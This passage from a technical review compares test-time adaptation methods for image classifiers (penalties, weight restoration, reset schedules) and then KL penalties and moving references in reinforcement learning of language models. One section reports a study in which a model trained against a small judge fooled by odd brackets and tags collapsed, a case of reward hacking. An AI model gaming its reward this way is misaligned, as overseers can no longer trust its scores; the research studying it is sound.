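Niu and colleagues also ran the method without its penalty, under the name ETA. Averaged over 15 kinds of severe corruption on ImageNet-C, with a reset before each kind, the error was 51.9% without the penalty and 52.2% with it. On the ten-class photographs, the error was 19.4% without the penalty and 19.7% with it. The penalty therefore limited adaptation enough to add about 0.3 points of error in both cases, and the improvement over Tent on corrupted images came from the filter.

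After adapting to severe noise, EATA, which includes the penalty, was much more accurate on clean source images than ETA, which omits it. Niu and colleagues show this difference in graphs without giving figures. In a run with no resets between corruptions, EATA stayed close to its original clean accuracy and its average error on corrupted images was 52.0%, while Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell toward zero after the first three corruptions. EATA differs from Tent in both the filter and the penalty, so the comparison with ETA is better evidence for the penalty itself. The models also kept adapting while they processed the clean images, so the clean scores include any recovery during that time.

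The evidence for the penalty is stronger on longer streams. Press and colleagues ran EATA with and without it, and on their medium-difficulty long stream only the version with the penalty beat the frozen source model.

Tan and colleagues kept the penalty and changed the training signal. Their method, EATA-C, compares the full network's prediction with that of a smaller network made by skipping random layers, and trains the smaller network to match the full one more closely. A second term lowers entropy when the two networks predict the same label and raises it when they don't. The table gives accuracy for a vision transformer on severe ImageNet-C corruptions, with a reset before each corruption.

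| Training signal | No filter, no penalty (%) | No filter, penalty (%) | Filter, no penalty (%) | Filter, penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 65.6 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| Entropy | 53.4 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Both | 65.9 | 66.4 | 65.3 | 65.9 |

The penalty added 0.3 to 0.6 points in five comparisons and subtracted 0.4 in the sixth, while replacing the entropy signal with agreement added about 12 to 13 points. But frequent resets leave little time for drift, so this test could reveal almost none of the penalty's main benefit. The results do suggest that a penalty need not reduce accuracy on shifted data when the training signal is sound.

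### PETAL and importance to the current batch

PETAL, introduced in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (Brahma and Rai, 2022), uses squared gradients to decide which weights to restore. It starts from CoTTA's student and teacher and adds a penalty for moving away from the source weights. The strength of the penalty on each weight depends on how much that weight varied during a few extra rounds of training on source data. After each update, PETAL squares the gradient of the loss on the current batch and returns the weights with the smallest squared gradients to their source values. It restores 3% of the weights on the ten-class photographs and 0.3% on ImageNet.

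Brahma and Rai reason that a weight with low Fisher information matters little under present conditions, so restoring it removes accumulated error without losing recent learning. EATA measures how much a weight matters to the source model's predictions, so the two rules can treat the same weight very differently.

| Importance to source data | Gradient on current batch | EATA | PETAL's restoration step |
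|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Holds the weight near its source value | Leaves the adapted value |
| High | Low | Holds the weight near its source value | May restore it |
| Low | High | Lets it adapt | Leaves the adapted value |
| Low | Low | Lets it drift | May restore it |

On a single pass through 15 severe corruptions of the ten-class photographs, PETAL's error was 16.37% with no restoration and 16.16% with CoTTA's random restoration of 1% of the weights. Restoring 3% of the weights, chosen by squared gradient, gave 15.95%. Restoring 3% at random gave 16.51%, worse than restoring none, so choosing by squared gradient lowered the error by 0.56 points at that rate. Repeated runs varied by only a few hundredths of a point, so the 0.21-point gain over CoTTA's random restoration is real but small. With 100 classes, the gain was 0.16 points (31.46% against 31.62%).

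PETAL's calculation also differs from the Fisher information because it averages the gradients over the batch before squaring them. If a weight's gradient is 1 for one image and -1 for another, the average is zero and PETAL may restore the weight, even though both predictions depend on it. EATA squares each image's gradient before averaging, so it would give that weight an importance of 1.

PETAL's rule carries a second risk in long runs. Random restoration limits drift because it eventually returns every weight to its source value, but PETAL's restoration step can skip a weight indefinitely if a steady push in the wrong direction keeps its gradient large. Only the separate penalty then limits that weight's drift, and the published single-pass tests are too short to show whether the penalty is enough.

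### Where importance is a poor guide

A weight's importance to the old task does not show whether a new update to it is right. In the one-weight example, a weight with kF = 4 moves 20% of the way to its new optimum whether that optimum corrects an error or entrenches one. A Fisher penalty therefore limits good and bad updates alike, as the other limits on movement do, but it leaves weights that matter little to the old task freer to change.

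Weights of low importance can drift far. If the learner's own signal pushes steadily with force g, the weight stops where the penalty's slope kF·d equals g, at a distance d = g/(kF). With k = 1 and g = 0.1, a weight with F = 1 stops at 0.1, while one with F = 0.01 stops at 10. The estimated damage to the source predictions, ½Fd², is 0.005 for the first and 0.5 for the second, a hundred times more for the less important weight. In practice, a weight that hardly affects predictions usually receives a weaker push as well. The danger is a weight that matters little in clear weather but a great deal in fog. Adding a small constant to every F would give each weight at least a weak pull, but would leave the learner less free to adapt.

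Kirkpatrick and colleagues found direct evidence that the Fisher estimates miss some important weights. They trained a network to play an Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that was larger on weights with a low F did less harm than noise spread evenly, which supports the idea that F indicates a weight's importance. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did just as much harm as the noise that was larger on low-F weights. They concluded that they were "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant".

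In Tan and colleagues' road-scene test, EATA declined slowly despite the penalty. A network labelled regions of images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, going through all four conditions ten times without a reset. EATA's average score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 56.9 in the first round to about 57.5 in the fourth, then fell to 56.2 by the tenth. That is below the unadapted model's 56.7, so EATA had collapsed by Press and colleagues' definition, though only slightly. Its score at night was still improving while the other three fell. EATA-C, which uses the same kind of penalty, scored 62.3 in the tenth round, so the training signal probably contributed more to EATA's decline than the penalty did.

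Importance estimates also go out of date, because F describes sensitivity near the weights used to compute it. In the u-times-v network, the importance of u is proportional to v². If v is 0.1 in the source model and grows to 1 during adaptation, u becomes a hundred times more important, but EATA's fixed penalty still gives u almost no protection. Recomputing F from recent images and their pseudo-labels would protect the weights the model now relies on, including those that cause its mistakes. A developer who has kept some source images can recompute F on those instead.

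Such images may be hard to find after deployment. A camera installed at the start of a foggy season might see no clear images for weeks, and if the detector let foggy ones through, the importances would reflect the wrong conditions. Niu and colleagues found that results were stable with as few as 300 images. But 300 images can't include all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and weights that serve only the missing ones may receive too little protection. The resulting loss would hardly show in average accuracy. If the developer still has the training data, it is safer to compute F before deployment, using a sample that deliberately includes rare classes, and store the result with the model.

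Like a uniform pull, the penalty can block a necessary change to an important weight. Suppose one weight sets the log-odds of an answer, and correct labels now put its optimum at the negative of its old value. The new answer becomes more likely than the old one only if the weight moves more than halfway to the new optimum, which requires kF to be less than h.

In the Bayesian version of EWC, h grows as data for the new task accumulate, so the evidence can eventually outweigh the penalty. If a learner instead averages its loss over each batch, h stays the same however long it runs, and when kF exceeds h, the learner keeps the old answer no matter how many correct labels it sees. For the learner to adopt the new answer, the developer has to lower k, or move the anchor to new weights and measure importance there. The developer should do this only with outside evidence that the new answer is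 right.

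## Resetting the model and choosing when to do it

A pull or a penalty can keep a learner near its source weights, but the learner may still carry its accumulated errors for as long as it runs. A reset restores the source weights, which removes all those errors at once but also erases everything useful the learner has picked up since it started. The harm from a reset therefore depends on how quickly the learner can relearn what it lost.

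### RDumb and the CCC benchmark

Press and colleagues built RDumb from ETA, which is EATA without its Fisher penalty. They added a rule that returns the adapted parameters to their source values after every 1,000 updates. With batches of 64 images, the model resets every 64,000 images.

They tested it on their benchmark of gradually changing images, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). As one corruption fades out and the next fades in, their severities change in steps of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5. A run of 7.5 million images takes about 117,000 updates. It is ten times as long as the usual test, which goes through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in turn and switches abruptly from one to the next.

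CCC also holds the difficulty steady. In the older test, a fall in accuracy could mean that the model was getting worse or that the next corruption was harder. Press and colleagues measured an unadapted ResNet-50 on every combination of corruptions and severities, using 463 million images, and then chose sequences that keep its accuracy close to 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Each difficulty has nine runs, with three orders of corruption at three speeds. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-50.

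| Method | Older stream (%) | CCC-Easy (%) | CCC-Medium (%) | CCC-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalization statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its penalty (ETA) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

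ETA and CoTTA look healthy on the older stream and collapse on CCC-Medium, where simply re-estimating the normalization statistics, with no training at all, does far better than either. RDumb and ETA use the same loss, so the rise from 1.1% to 38.9% is good evidence for resetting itself. The comparison with CoTTA is less informative. CoTTA trains on its teacher's pseudo-labels, and its learning rate in this test was 0.01, 40 times RDumb's, so the result can't settle whether full resets work better than random restoration. (The paper also names two different optimizers for RDumb, so anyone reproducing it should check the published code.)

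EATA's results depend on how it is tuned. On a short stream of corruptions kept out of the main tests, the best penalty strength was 100, far below the published 2,000. Using 100 raised EATA's accuracy on the older stream to 46.7%, level with RDumb, but cut its accuracy on CCC-Hard from 8.7% to 3.8%. The model drifts little on a short stream, so tuning on one favours a penalty too weak for long use.

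EATA also failed on a vision transformer. On CCC-Medium the unadapted transformer scored 42.0%, EATA 38.5% and RDumb 50.2%. This failure didn't show up on the older stream, where EATA beat the unadapted model by 44.4% to 40.1%. Strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy further, to 27.8% at a strength of 3,000 and 16.5% at 4,000. Press and colleagues don't explain this, but a very strong penalty may make each update overshoot the source value. They may also have put EATA at a disadvantage by estimating the importances from the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream, whereas EATA's design calls for images that resemble the source data.

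Resets did not win everywhere. Across nine networks, RDumb beat EATA on seven at medium difficulty and on five at the hardest.

### How often to reset

Press and colleagues chose the reset interval using the four corruptions they had set aside, repeating them until the model had seen 750,000 images. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 44.4% at 250, 46.0% at 500, 46.7% at 1,000, 46.5% at 1,500 and 46.4% at 2,000.

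Frequent resets do little harm here because the model relearns quickly. On a new corruption, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. ETA probably relearns quickly partly because it trains few settings and because the new normalization statistics supply much of the improvement on the first batch.

A rough calculation shows how to balance the two costs. Let A be the accuracy lost to relearning after one reset, added up over the updates it takes, and let d be the accuracy lost to drift with each further update. With a reset every T updates, the average loss is about

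A/T + dT/2,

which is smallest when T = √(2A/d). Fitting this to the six results gives an A of about 680 percentage-point updates (equivalent to losing 3.4 points for 200 updates) and a d of about 0.0008 points. The fitted curve passes within 0.4 points of every result and puts the best interval near 1,300. Because of the square root, a learner that takes four times as long to relearn should wait only about twice as long between resets.

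The formula assumes that drift does steady damage, which stops being true when a model collapses. ETA doesn't collapse in 750,000 images, so its small loss at an interval of 2,000 updates is weak evidence about the danger of long intervals on a stream like CCC. A developer who is unsure of the drift rate is safer with a shorter interval. In this test, halving the interval from 1,000 to 500 updates reduced performance by 0.7 points.

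### What a short stream can miss

A more recent experiment seems to suggest that resets are unnecessary. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran three methods without resets on 256 batches of small photographs from ten classes. The stream cycled through six severe corruptions in blocks of 32 batches, so random noise and motion blur each appeared twice. None of the methods collapsed. Tent's accuracy on random noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% the second.

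Of the three methods, only Tent provides much evidence about drift. One of the others re-estimates normalization statistics without training, so it has no errors to accumulate. The third was a version of EATA whose filter seems to have blocked most of its learning, since its accuracy in the study's main tests differed from the statistics-only method's by an average of 0.09 points.

The stream was also short. At 200 images per batch, the size used in the main tests, it would contain about 51,000 images, less than 1% of a CCC run. ETA was still 26 points above the unadapted model after 750,000 images on the older stream, yet it collapsed on CCC-Medium. Press and colleagues built a two-class example in which Tent's accuracy rises and then falls, because training moves the model past a good setting towards one that is more confident but less accurate. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence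 that a model won't collapse later. Guha Majumdar and Saha list longer streams among the things they didn't test.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Press and colleagues ran Tent on the same ten-class benchmark for 100 million images without a collapse, but with 100 classes it collapses quickly. In *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) ran Tent through 15 corruptions of 10,000 images each, with the same optimizer and learning rate that Guha Majumdar and Saha used. Tent's error rose from 37.5% on the first corruption to 96.9% on the last. By the third, within the first 240 batches, it was already 44.3%, compared with 39.0% for the unadapted model. Niloy and colleagues suggest that more classes make the model's own labels less reliable. So the 2026 finding is probably right about ten-class photographs,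 but it offers little reassurance to someone deploying a model with hundreds of classes.

### Resets triggered by a signal

RDumb resets on a schedule, however well the model is doing, while other methods reset only when they detect a possible failure. SAR, a 2023 successor to EATA, filters images in a similar way and adds updates meant to find weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It resets the model when the entropy loss falls abnormally low, which may mean the model is giving every image the same label.

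Extreme confidence may come too late to be a useful warning, because a model can lose much of its accuracy before all its predictions become extremely confident. When Lim and colleagues added SAR's reset rule to ROID, the method with fixed 1% weight averaging, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell from 11.8% to 5.3% and hardly changed at the easier levels. Weight size is also a late signal. In Press and colleagues' run without resets, the weights grew steadily, but the growth became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed.

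Niloy and colleagues decide when to reset by monitoring the inputs. A frozen copy of the source model processes each batch, and their method records the mean and variance of the activity in every channel of the copy's last block. Because the copy never trains, the adapting model's errors can't distort these statistics. The method compares them with running averages from earlier batches, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and divides the result by the largest value seen so far. This gives a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the running averages move towards the new batch. The number shrinks as the averages settle on the current conditions and jumps when the conditions change. If it rises more than 15 standard deviations above its recent average, the method returns the adapting model to its source weights before predicting on that batch.

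When changes are abrupt, resetting the model at detected changes works almost as well as resetting it at known ones. On the 100-class stream, Tent's average error was 68.4% without resets, 31.6% with resets at detected changes and 31.3% when the experimenters reset it by hand at each change. On ImageNet-C the figures were 69.5%, 60.1% and 59.9%. Plain Tent with either kind of reset did slightly better there than CoTTA (62.2%) and EATA (61.4%).

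These tests don't cover gradual changes in conditions. In a stream like CCC, the running averages could follow each small step without producing a peak. The alarm also wouldn't go off if the model deteriorated during a long spell of unchanging fog. DA-TTA is another method that resets when it detects a large shift from the source data. Lim and colleagues found that adding its reset rule to ROID raised accuracy on CCC-Hard from 11.8% to 15.5% but lowered it by about 4 points on each of the easier CCC levels.

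### Adaptive and Selective Reset

Lim and colleagues based their own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), on the model's predictions. For each batch, ASR averages the logits, which are the raw scores the network gives each class, and converts the averages into probabilities p̂. It then computes the concentration

C = Σ p̂ log p̂.

Concentration is entropy with its sign reversed, so it reaches its highest value, zero, when one class has all the probability. With four classes, an even spread gives −1.39, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give −0.94, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give −0.17. In a test of ETA on CCC-Hard, the correlation between concentration and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88.

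A high concentration can be correct, since a camera outside a bus depot sees mostly buses. ASR therefore compares C with a running average of its past values and resets the model when C is higher. After a reset, the average restarts from a deliberately high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset can occur. The average also changes more slowly when the current model's predictions often differ from the source model's, so a drifting model's narrow predictions can't quickly raise the average enough to prevent a reset.

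ASR usually resets only part of the network. Lim and colleagues cite earlier findings that damage from wrong labels begins near the output, so ASR starts with the last layers and works backwards. On ResNet-50, the share of layers it resets is 0.5 plus 20 times the amount by which C exceeds its average. If the excess is 0.01, ASR resets the last 70% of the layers, and if it is 0.025 or more, ASR resets them all.

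To recover what a reset erases, ASR averages the adapted weights and their squared gradients between resets, then blends these into longer-running averages at each reset. A Fisher-weighted penalty draws the learner towards the averaged weights, most strongly for weights whose squared gradients were large. Unlike EATA's penalty, which anchors the learner to the source model, this one anchors it to its own past, so past errors can return. Averaging evenly over the period between resets reduces the influence of the last weights before a reset, which are likely to be the most damaged. When Lim and colleagues deliberately delayed resets a little, accuracy on a repeating stream fell from 36.9% to 28.3% with ETA and from 41.6% to 38.1% with ROID.

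The next table shows their main comparison on CCC, again with ResNet-50. ReservoirTTA is a 2025 method designed for conditions that change and recur.

| Method | CCC-Easy (%) | CCC-Medium (%) | CCC-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| PeTTA | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| CMF | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
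| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 50.9 | 40.9 | 13.7 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Lim and colleagues report a 44.12% improvement on CCC-Hard relative to the 15.41% accuracy of ROID with RDumb's resets. The absolute gain is 6.8 percentage points, to 22.21%, so the best method still misclassifies nearly four in five images.

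ASR's lead is smaller, and sometimes absent, on easier streams. With EATA as the base method, ReservoirTTA beat ASR at the easy and medium levels (51.5% against 50.4%, and 42.0% against 40.8%) but scored only 7.6% on CCC-Hard, where ASR scored 16.2%. On a vision transformer, REM, a 2025 method without resets, beat ROID with ASR by more than 4 points at the two easier levels but trailed it by 17 points at the hardest. Lim and colleagues tuned ASR on 5% of one CCC-Hard run, which may have favoured it at that level, although the same settings did well on other datasets.

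They reran every method in a shared code base, and some results differ sharply from earlier ones. ETA scored 19.0% on CCC-Medium, compared with 1.1% in Press and colleagues' test. EATA scored 0.8% on CCC-Hard, below the unadapted model, where Press and colleagues had found 8.7%. Implementation details evidently matter a lot near the point of collapse, so comparing methods within one table is safer than comparing them across the two.

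Lim and colleagues tested how much each part of ASR contributes by removing or replacing it, running each version once at each of three difficulties and averaging the scores. ROID alone averaged 33.9%, and the complete ASR averaged 38.3%. Replacing the alarm with a reset every 20,000 updates lowered ASR's average to 35.9%, and resetting every layer at each alarm lowered it to 35.4%. Removing the recovery penalty lowered it only to 37.8%. Always resetting the last half of the layers gave 37.9%, so the formula that varies the share of layers reset adds only 0.4 points, and a developer could reasonably leave it out.

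The same tests show that a reset interval that suits one method may not suit another. With ASR's other parts in place, resetting every 20,000 updates worked best of the four fixed intervals tried, while resetting every 1,000 gave an average of just 7.7%. RDumb's full resets, added to ROID, gave 34.5% with the same 1,000-update interval. Lim and colleagues don't explain ASR's failure, but frequent resets evidently interact badly with something else in the method.

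### How resets fail

The most direct drawback of a full reset is that accuracy tends to drop right afterwards. Lim and colleagues measured RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset on CCC-Hard. About 60% of the resets helped, by an average of 4.3 points, and about 40% hurt, by an average of 11.6. On average, a reset lowered accuracy by around 2 points in the short run, even though resetting raised ETA's average accuracy over the whole stream from 0.3% to 9.8%. A developer who judged resets by their immediate effect would abandon a method that was keeping the model working.

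After a harmful reset, RDumb needed an average of 214 batches to return to its earlier level. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up 20% of the stream, but that is true only if every reset causes a drop. If 40% of resets do, the share is closer to 9%. Harmful resets were about as common with ASR, but they caused a drop of only 2.5 points, and recovery took 32 batches.

Resets also discard knowledge that the learner could have reused. In Niloy and colleagues' ImageNet-C test, three similar kinds of noise came first. On the third, Tent's error was 69.7% without resets and 73.8% when the experimenters reset it at each change, evidently because what it had learned from the first two was still useful. Lim and colleagues repeated four severe corruptions 20 times. ROID and ETA had not been collapsing in this test, so RDumb's reset schedule only did harm, lowering ROID's average accuracy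 from 38.0% to 37.2% and ETA's from 35.9% to 34.7%.

ASR did better on that stream, raising ROID's average to 41.6%. But ETA with ASR did worse than plain ETA on each of the first seven passes, by up to 3.8 points, and did better only from the eighth. A deployment that ended after 100,000 images would have done better without ASR.

An alarm can also fail to go off. ASR's alarm is sensitive to how it is built: averaging the probabilities instead of the raw scores cut accuracy on CCC-Hard to 0.7%. In another variant, the running average followed recent batches more quickly as the model moved away from its source, and accuracy fell to 4.1%, presumably because the average tracked the growing concentration too closely for the alarm to detect it. ASR also does poorly with small batches. On CCC-Easy, it scored 25.6% with four images per batch and 6.5% with two, both below the unadapted model, though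 normalization statistics from so few images probably also contributed.

Some errors don't change the concentration of predictions, so measuring it more accurately would not catch them. If a classifier began labeling every van a bus and every bus a van, its predictions would be as varied as before and ASR would not trigger a reset. RDumb would undo the error at its next scheduled reset. Averages over benchmark streams don't reveal this advantage of a fixed schedule. Unnecessary resets seem less serious than missed errors. In one short test by Lim and colleagues, lowering the threshold so that ASR reset more often slightly improved accuracy.

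No timing rule can help if the source model is a poor starting point. In the two-answer example, a learner that gives the right answer with probability 0.4 returns to 0.4 at every reset and then starts falling again. In one of Press and colleagues' tests, a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation. Low starting accuracy doesn't always prevent improvement, since RDumb raised ResNet-50 from 1.5% to 9.6% on the same benchmark. But new normalization statistics alone brought ResNet-50 to 6.8%, and a Swin transformer can't gain this way because it has no stored batch averages to replace.

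Full resets also cause problems when the right answer to a question changes permanently. Each reset restores the old answer and erases any correction the learner had gained from outside labels. A developer can reset to a later saved state instead but, as with moving an anchor, needs outside evidence that the later state is better, such as a test on labelled cases.

### Resets that restore the ability to learn

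In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from the rewards its actions earn, engineers use resets to restore plasticity, the capacity to keep learning from new experience. A network can lose plasticity after long training. One remedy is to give some of its layers, often the last ones, new random weights while keeping the stored record of past actions and rewards. The network performs worse for a while and then relearns from that record, sometimes reaching a higher level than before. Unlike RDumb, which restores a model that already works, this kind of reset discards working weights so that the network can learn again. The network can recover because the stored rewards came from the environment, whereas a classifier with random final layers and no labels would have nothing reliable to relearn from.

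## Holding a language model near a reference policy

Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually penalize the model for moving away from the reference policy, a saved copy of the model. Like PeTTA's penalty on predictions, this limits changes in the model's output probabilities rather than in its weights. Weight changes that don't affect the responses incur no penalty, so engineers don't have to estimate which weights matter. But they compute the penalty only on the training prompts, so the model's responses to other prompts can still drift.

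### KL divergence and the regularized optimum

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability of response y under the model in training and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference. The divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

summed over all possible responses. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and large when the model often produces responses that the reference almost never would. Moving a two-answer question from 0.60 to 0.80 gives a divergence of about 0.09. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses they sample.

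With r(y) as the reward and b as the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − b · KL(π‖π_ref).

To find the best possible policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = b log Z + b log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = b log Z − b · KL(π‖π*).

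The first term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/b) and normalized.

In the two-answer example, the majority answer earns 1 and the other earns 0, so the optimum raises the majority answer's log-odds by 1/b. With b = 1, the learners that start at 0.6 and 0.4 stop at 0.80 and 0.20, the same limit as before. With b = 0.2, they end at 0.996 and 0.004. Measured in log-odds, any value of b reduces the correct learner's gain and the mistaken learner's loss by the same amount.

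Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the reward is right. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school word problems with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that compared the final answer with the known one, and the other from a small language model judge that odd brackets and tags could mislead. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on test problems.

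| Reward | Model size | Before training (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the program's reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points and the larger one's by almost nothing. With the judge, the larger model collapsed without the penalty and improved by 18 points with it. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune b for these problems, so a weaker penalty might have lowered the smaller model's score less.

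### ProRL and the moving reference

A fixed reference eventually stops the learner from improving, even when the reward is right. Let p be the probability of the rewarded answer, z its log-odds and z_ref its log-odds under the reference. The slope of the objective with respect to z is

p(1 − p) · [1 − b(z − z_ref)],

which falls to zero when z has moved by 1/b. Suppose the correct answer to a hard question has a probability of 0.01 and a program can confirm it. With b = 1, the optimum is only 0.027, and more training can't raise it further. A smaller b would allow more improvement but would also let the learner move further towards wrong answers that earn a reward.

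The alternative is to copy the current policy into the reference. The penalty then drops to zero, and the learner can move by another 1/b. On the hard question, the probability reaches 0.60 after five such rounds and 0.995 after ten. If each round reaches its optimum, n rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(nr/b) before normalizing. A single round with the original reference and a penalty coefficient of b/n has the same optimum.

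ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is a training recipe that moves the reference in this way. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes its use on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write out its reasoning. The training set had 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with rewards that a program could compute. The penalty for moving away from the reference had a strength of 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, NVIDIA did a "hard reset", which copied a recent snapshot of the policy into the reference and reinitialized the optimizer. Reinitializing erases the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, which partly reflect the penalty relative to the old reference.

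Training took eight runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. Run 1 left out instruction following and ended when validation scores became unstable. Run 2 kept the same settings but began with a hard reset, and scores rose again. Run 3 added instruction following and ended when responses suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model repeated answers and failed to stop. Runs 4 and 5 penalized responses that didn't end properly, until progress levelled off. Runs 6 and 7 doubled the number of responses per question to 32 and included two hard resets. Run 8 went back to 16 responses and doubled the length limit.

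The final model beat the starting one by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker. NVIDIA also timed its interventions using validation questions that included parts of the final benchmarks, which may have inflated the results.

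It's hard to tell how much the moving reference contributed. NVIDIA's ablations cover the sampling temperature, the limits on how much one update can change a response's probability, the filtering of questions that the model always or never solves, and several ways to keep responses varied. A small KL penalty preserved variety better than none. The evidence for hard resets is a before-and-after comparison. Scores on competitive programming dropped sharply when NVIDIA simply extended Run 1, and they recovered after a reset. No run reset only the reference or only the optimizer. NVIDIA also doesn't make clear whether training resumed from the degraded weights or from a snapshot saved before the drop.

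According to NVIDIA, the penalty gradually comes to dominate the training loss and shrinks the updates. That may happen once little reward is left to gain. But with b at 0.0001, the divergence would have to reach 10,000 to cancel a reward of 1, so the optimizer reset could account for much of the recovery.

### Elastic Reset

Moving the reference changes the penalty on later updates but not the learner's weights, so its responses stay the same until the next update. RDumb instead keeps a saved state fixed and resets the learner to it.

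Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, also moves the learner. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the method keeps a running average of the learner's weights. At regular intervals it replaces the learner's weights with this average, then resets the average to the starting model's weights. The learner keeps part of what it has learned, and the next average again includes some of the starting model's weights.

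The two-answer example shows how this limits drift, if we treat log-odds like weights. Suppose a steady wrong push moves the learner by 0.001 per update, the average moves 0.1% of the way toward the learner at each update, and a reset comes every 1,000 updates. By the first reset, the learner has moved by 1 and the average by about 0.37, so the learner returns to 0.37. It is at 0.60 and 0.75 after the next two resets, and approaches 1 after later ones. A learner that started with a probability of 0.4 for the right answer would therefore stay at or above 0.20 after each reset, though it could fall to about 0.08 just before one. If the developer instead kept moving the reference to the learner's current state, nothing would limit the total drift. Elastic Reset limits correct learning as much as it limits drift.

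### Coverage collapse

ProRL's developers moved the reference because learning had stalled. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give another reason to move it, which is that a learner with a fixed reference can almost stop producing its best responses on the way to a higher reward. They define a policy's coverage as the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of a highest-reward response. This is the average number of samples needed to see one such response, so lower is better. If the probability is 0.25 on every prompt, coverage is 4.

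Coverage can get worse while the average reward rises. Suppose a question has three possible answers: the best one, with probability 0.20 and reward 1; a near miss, with probability 0.70 and reward 0.95; and a bad one, with probability 0.10 and reward 0. The average reward is 0.865. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, with a step size of 1, each answer's score changes by its probability times its reward minus the average, that is, by probability × (reward − 0.865). The best answer's score rises by 0.20 × 0.135 = 0.027, while the near miss's rises by 0.70 × 0.085 ≈ 0.060, because the model produces it more often. After normalizing, the average reward rises to 0.876, but the probability of the best answer falls to 0.198.

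Huang and colleagues prove that the decline can be far more severe. For any small reward gap ε, they construct a single question on which the starting model has a coverage of at most 6, and they train with exact gradients to exclude sampling noise. Before the policy can stay within ε of the maximum reward, its coverage must first reach a value that grows exponentially with 1/√ε, and the number of updates grows at least in proportion to that value. Yet sampling from the starting model would produce a best answer within about six attempts on average.

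A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this. The policy can get within ε of the maximum reward only if b is roughly as small as ε, and a penalty that weak resists strongly only after the best answer has become extremely rare.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a strong penalty and move the reference repeatedly. In each round, the current policy becomes the reference and the learner trains until it is close to the regularized optimum. Reaching that optimum exactly never makes the best answer less likely, because exp(r/b) is largest for the highest reward. In the three-answer example with b = 1, one exact round raises the probability of the best answer from 0.20 to 0.22. After n exact rounds, the gap to the maximum reward is at most (b log C)/n, where C is the starting coverage.

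Real training only approximates each round's optimum, so the main theorem allows for some error. If the learner's KL divergence from the optimum is at most 1/(64CT² log(eT)) in each of T rounds, the final gap is at most b log(2C)/T, and on most prompts every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model. With C = 6, b = 1 and T = 25, the gap is at most 0.10. But the permitted divergence is only about one millionth per round, and the guarantee about best responses covers at least 76% of prompts, not all. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per round, whereas their theory requires solving each round fairly accurately.

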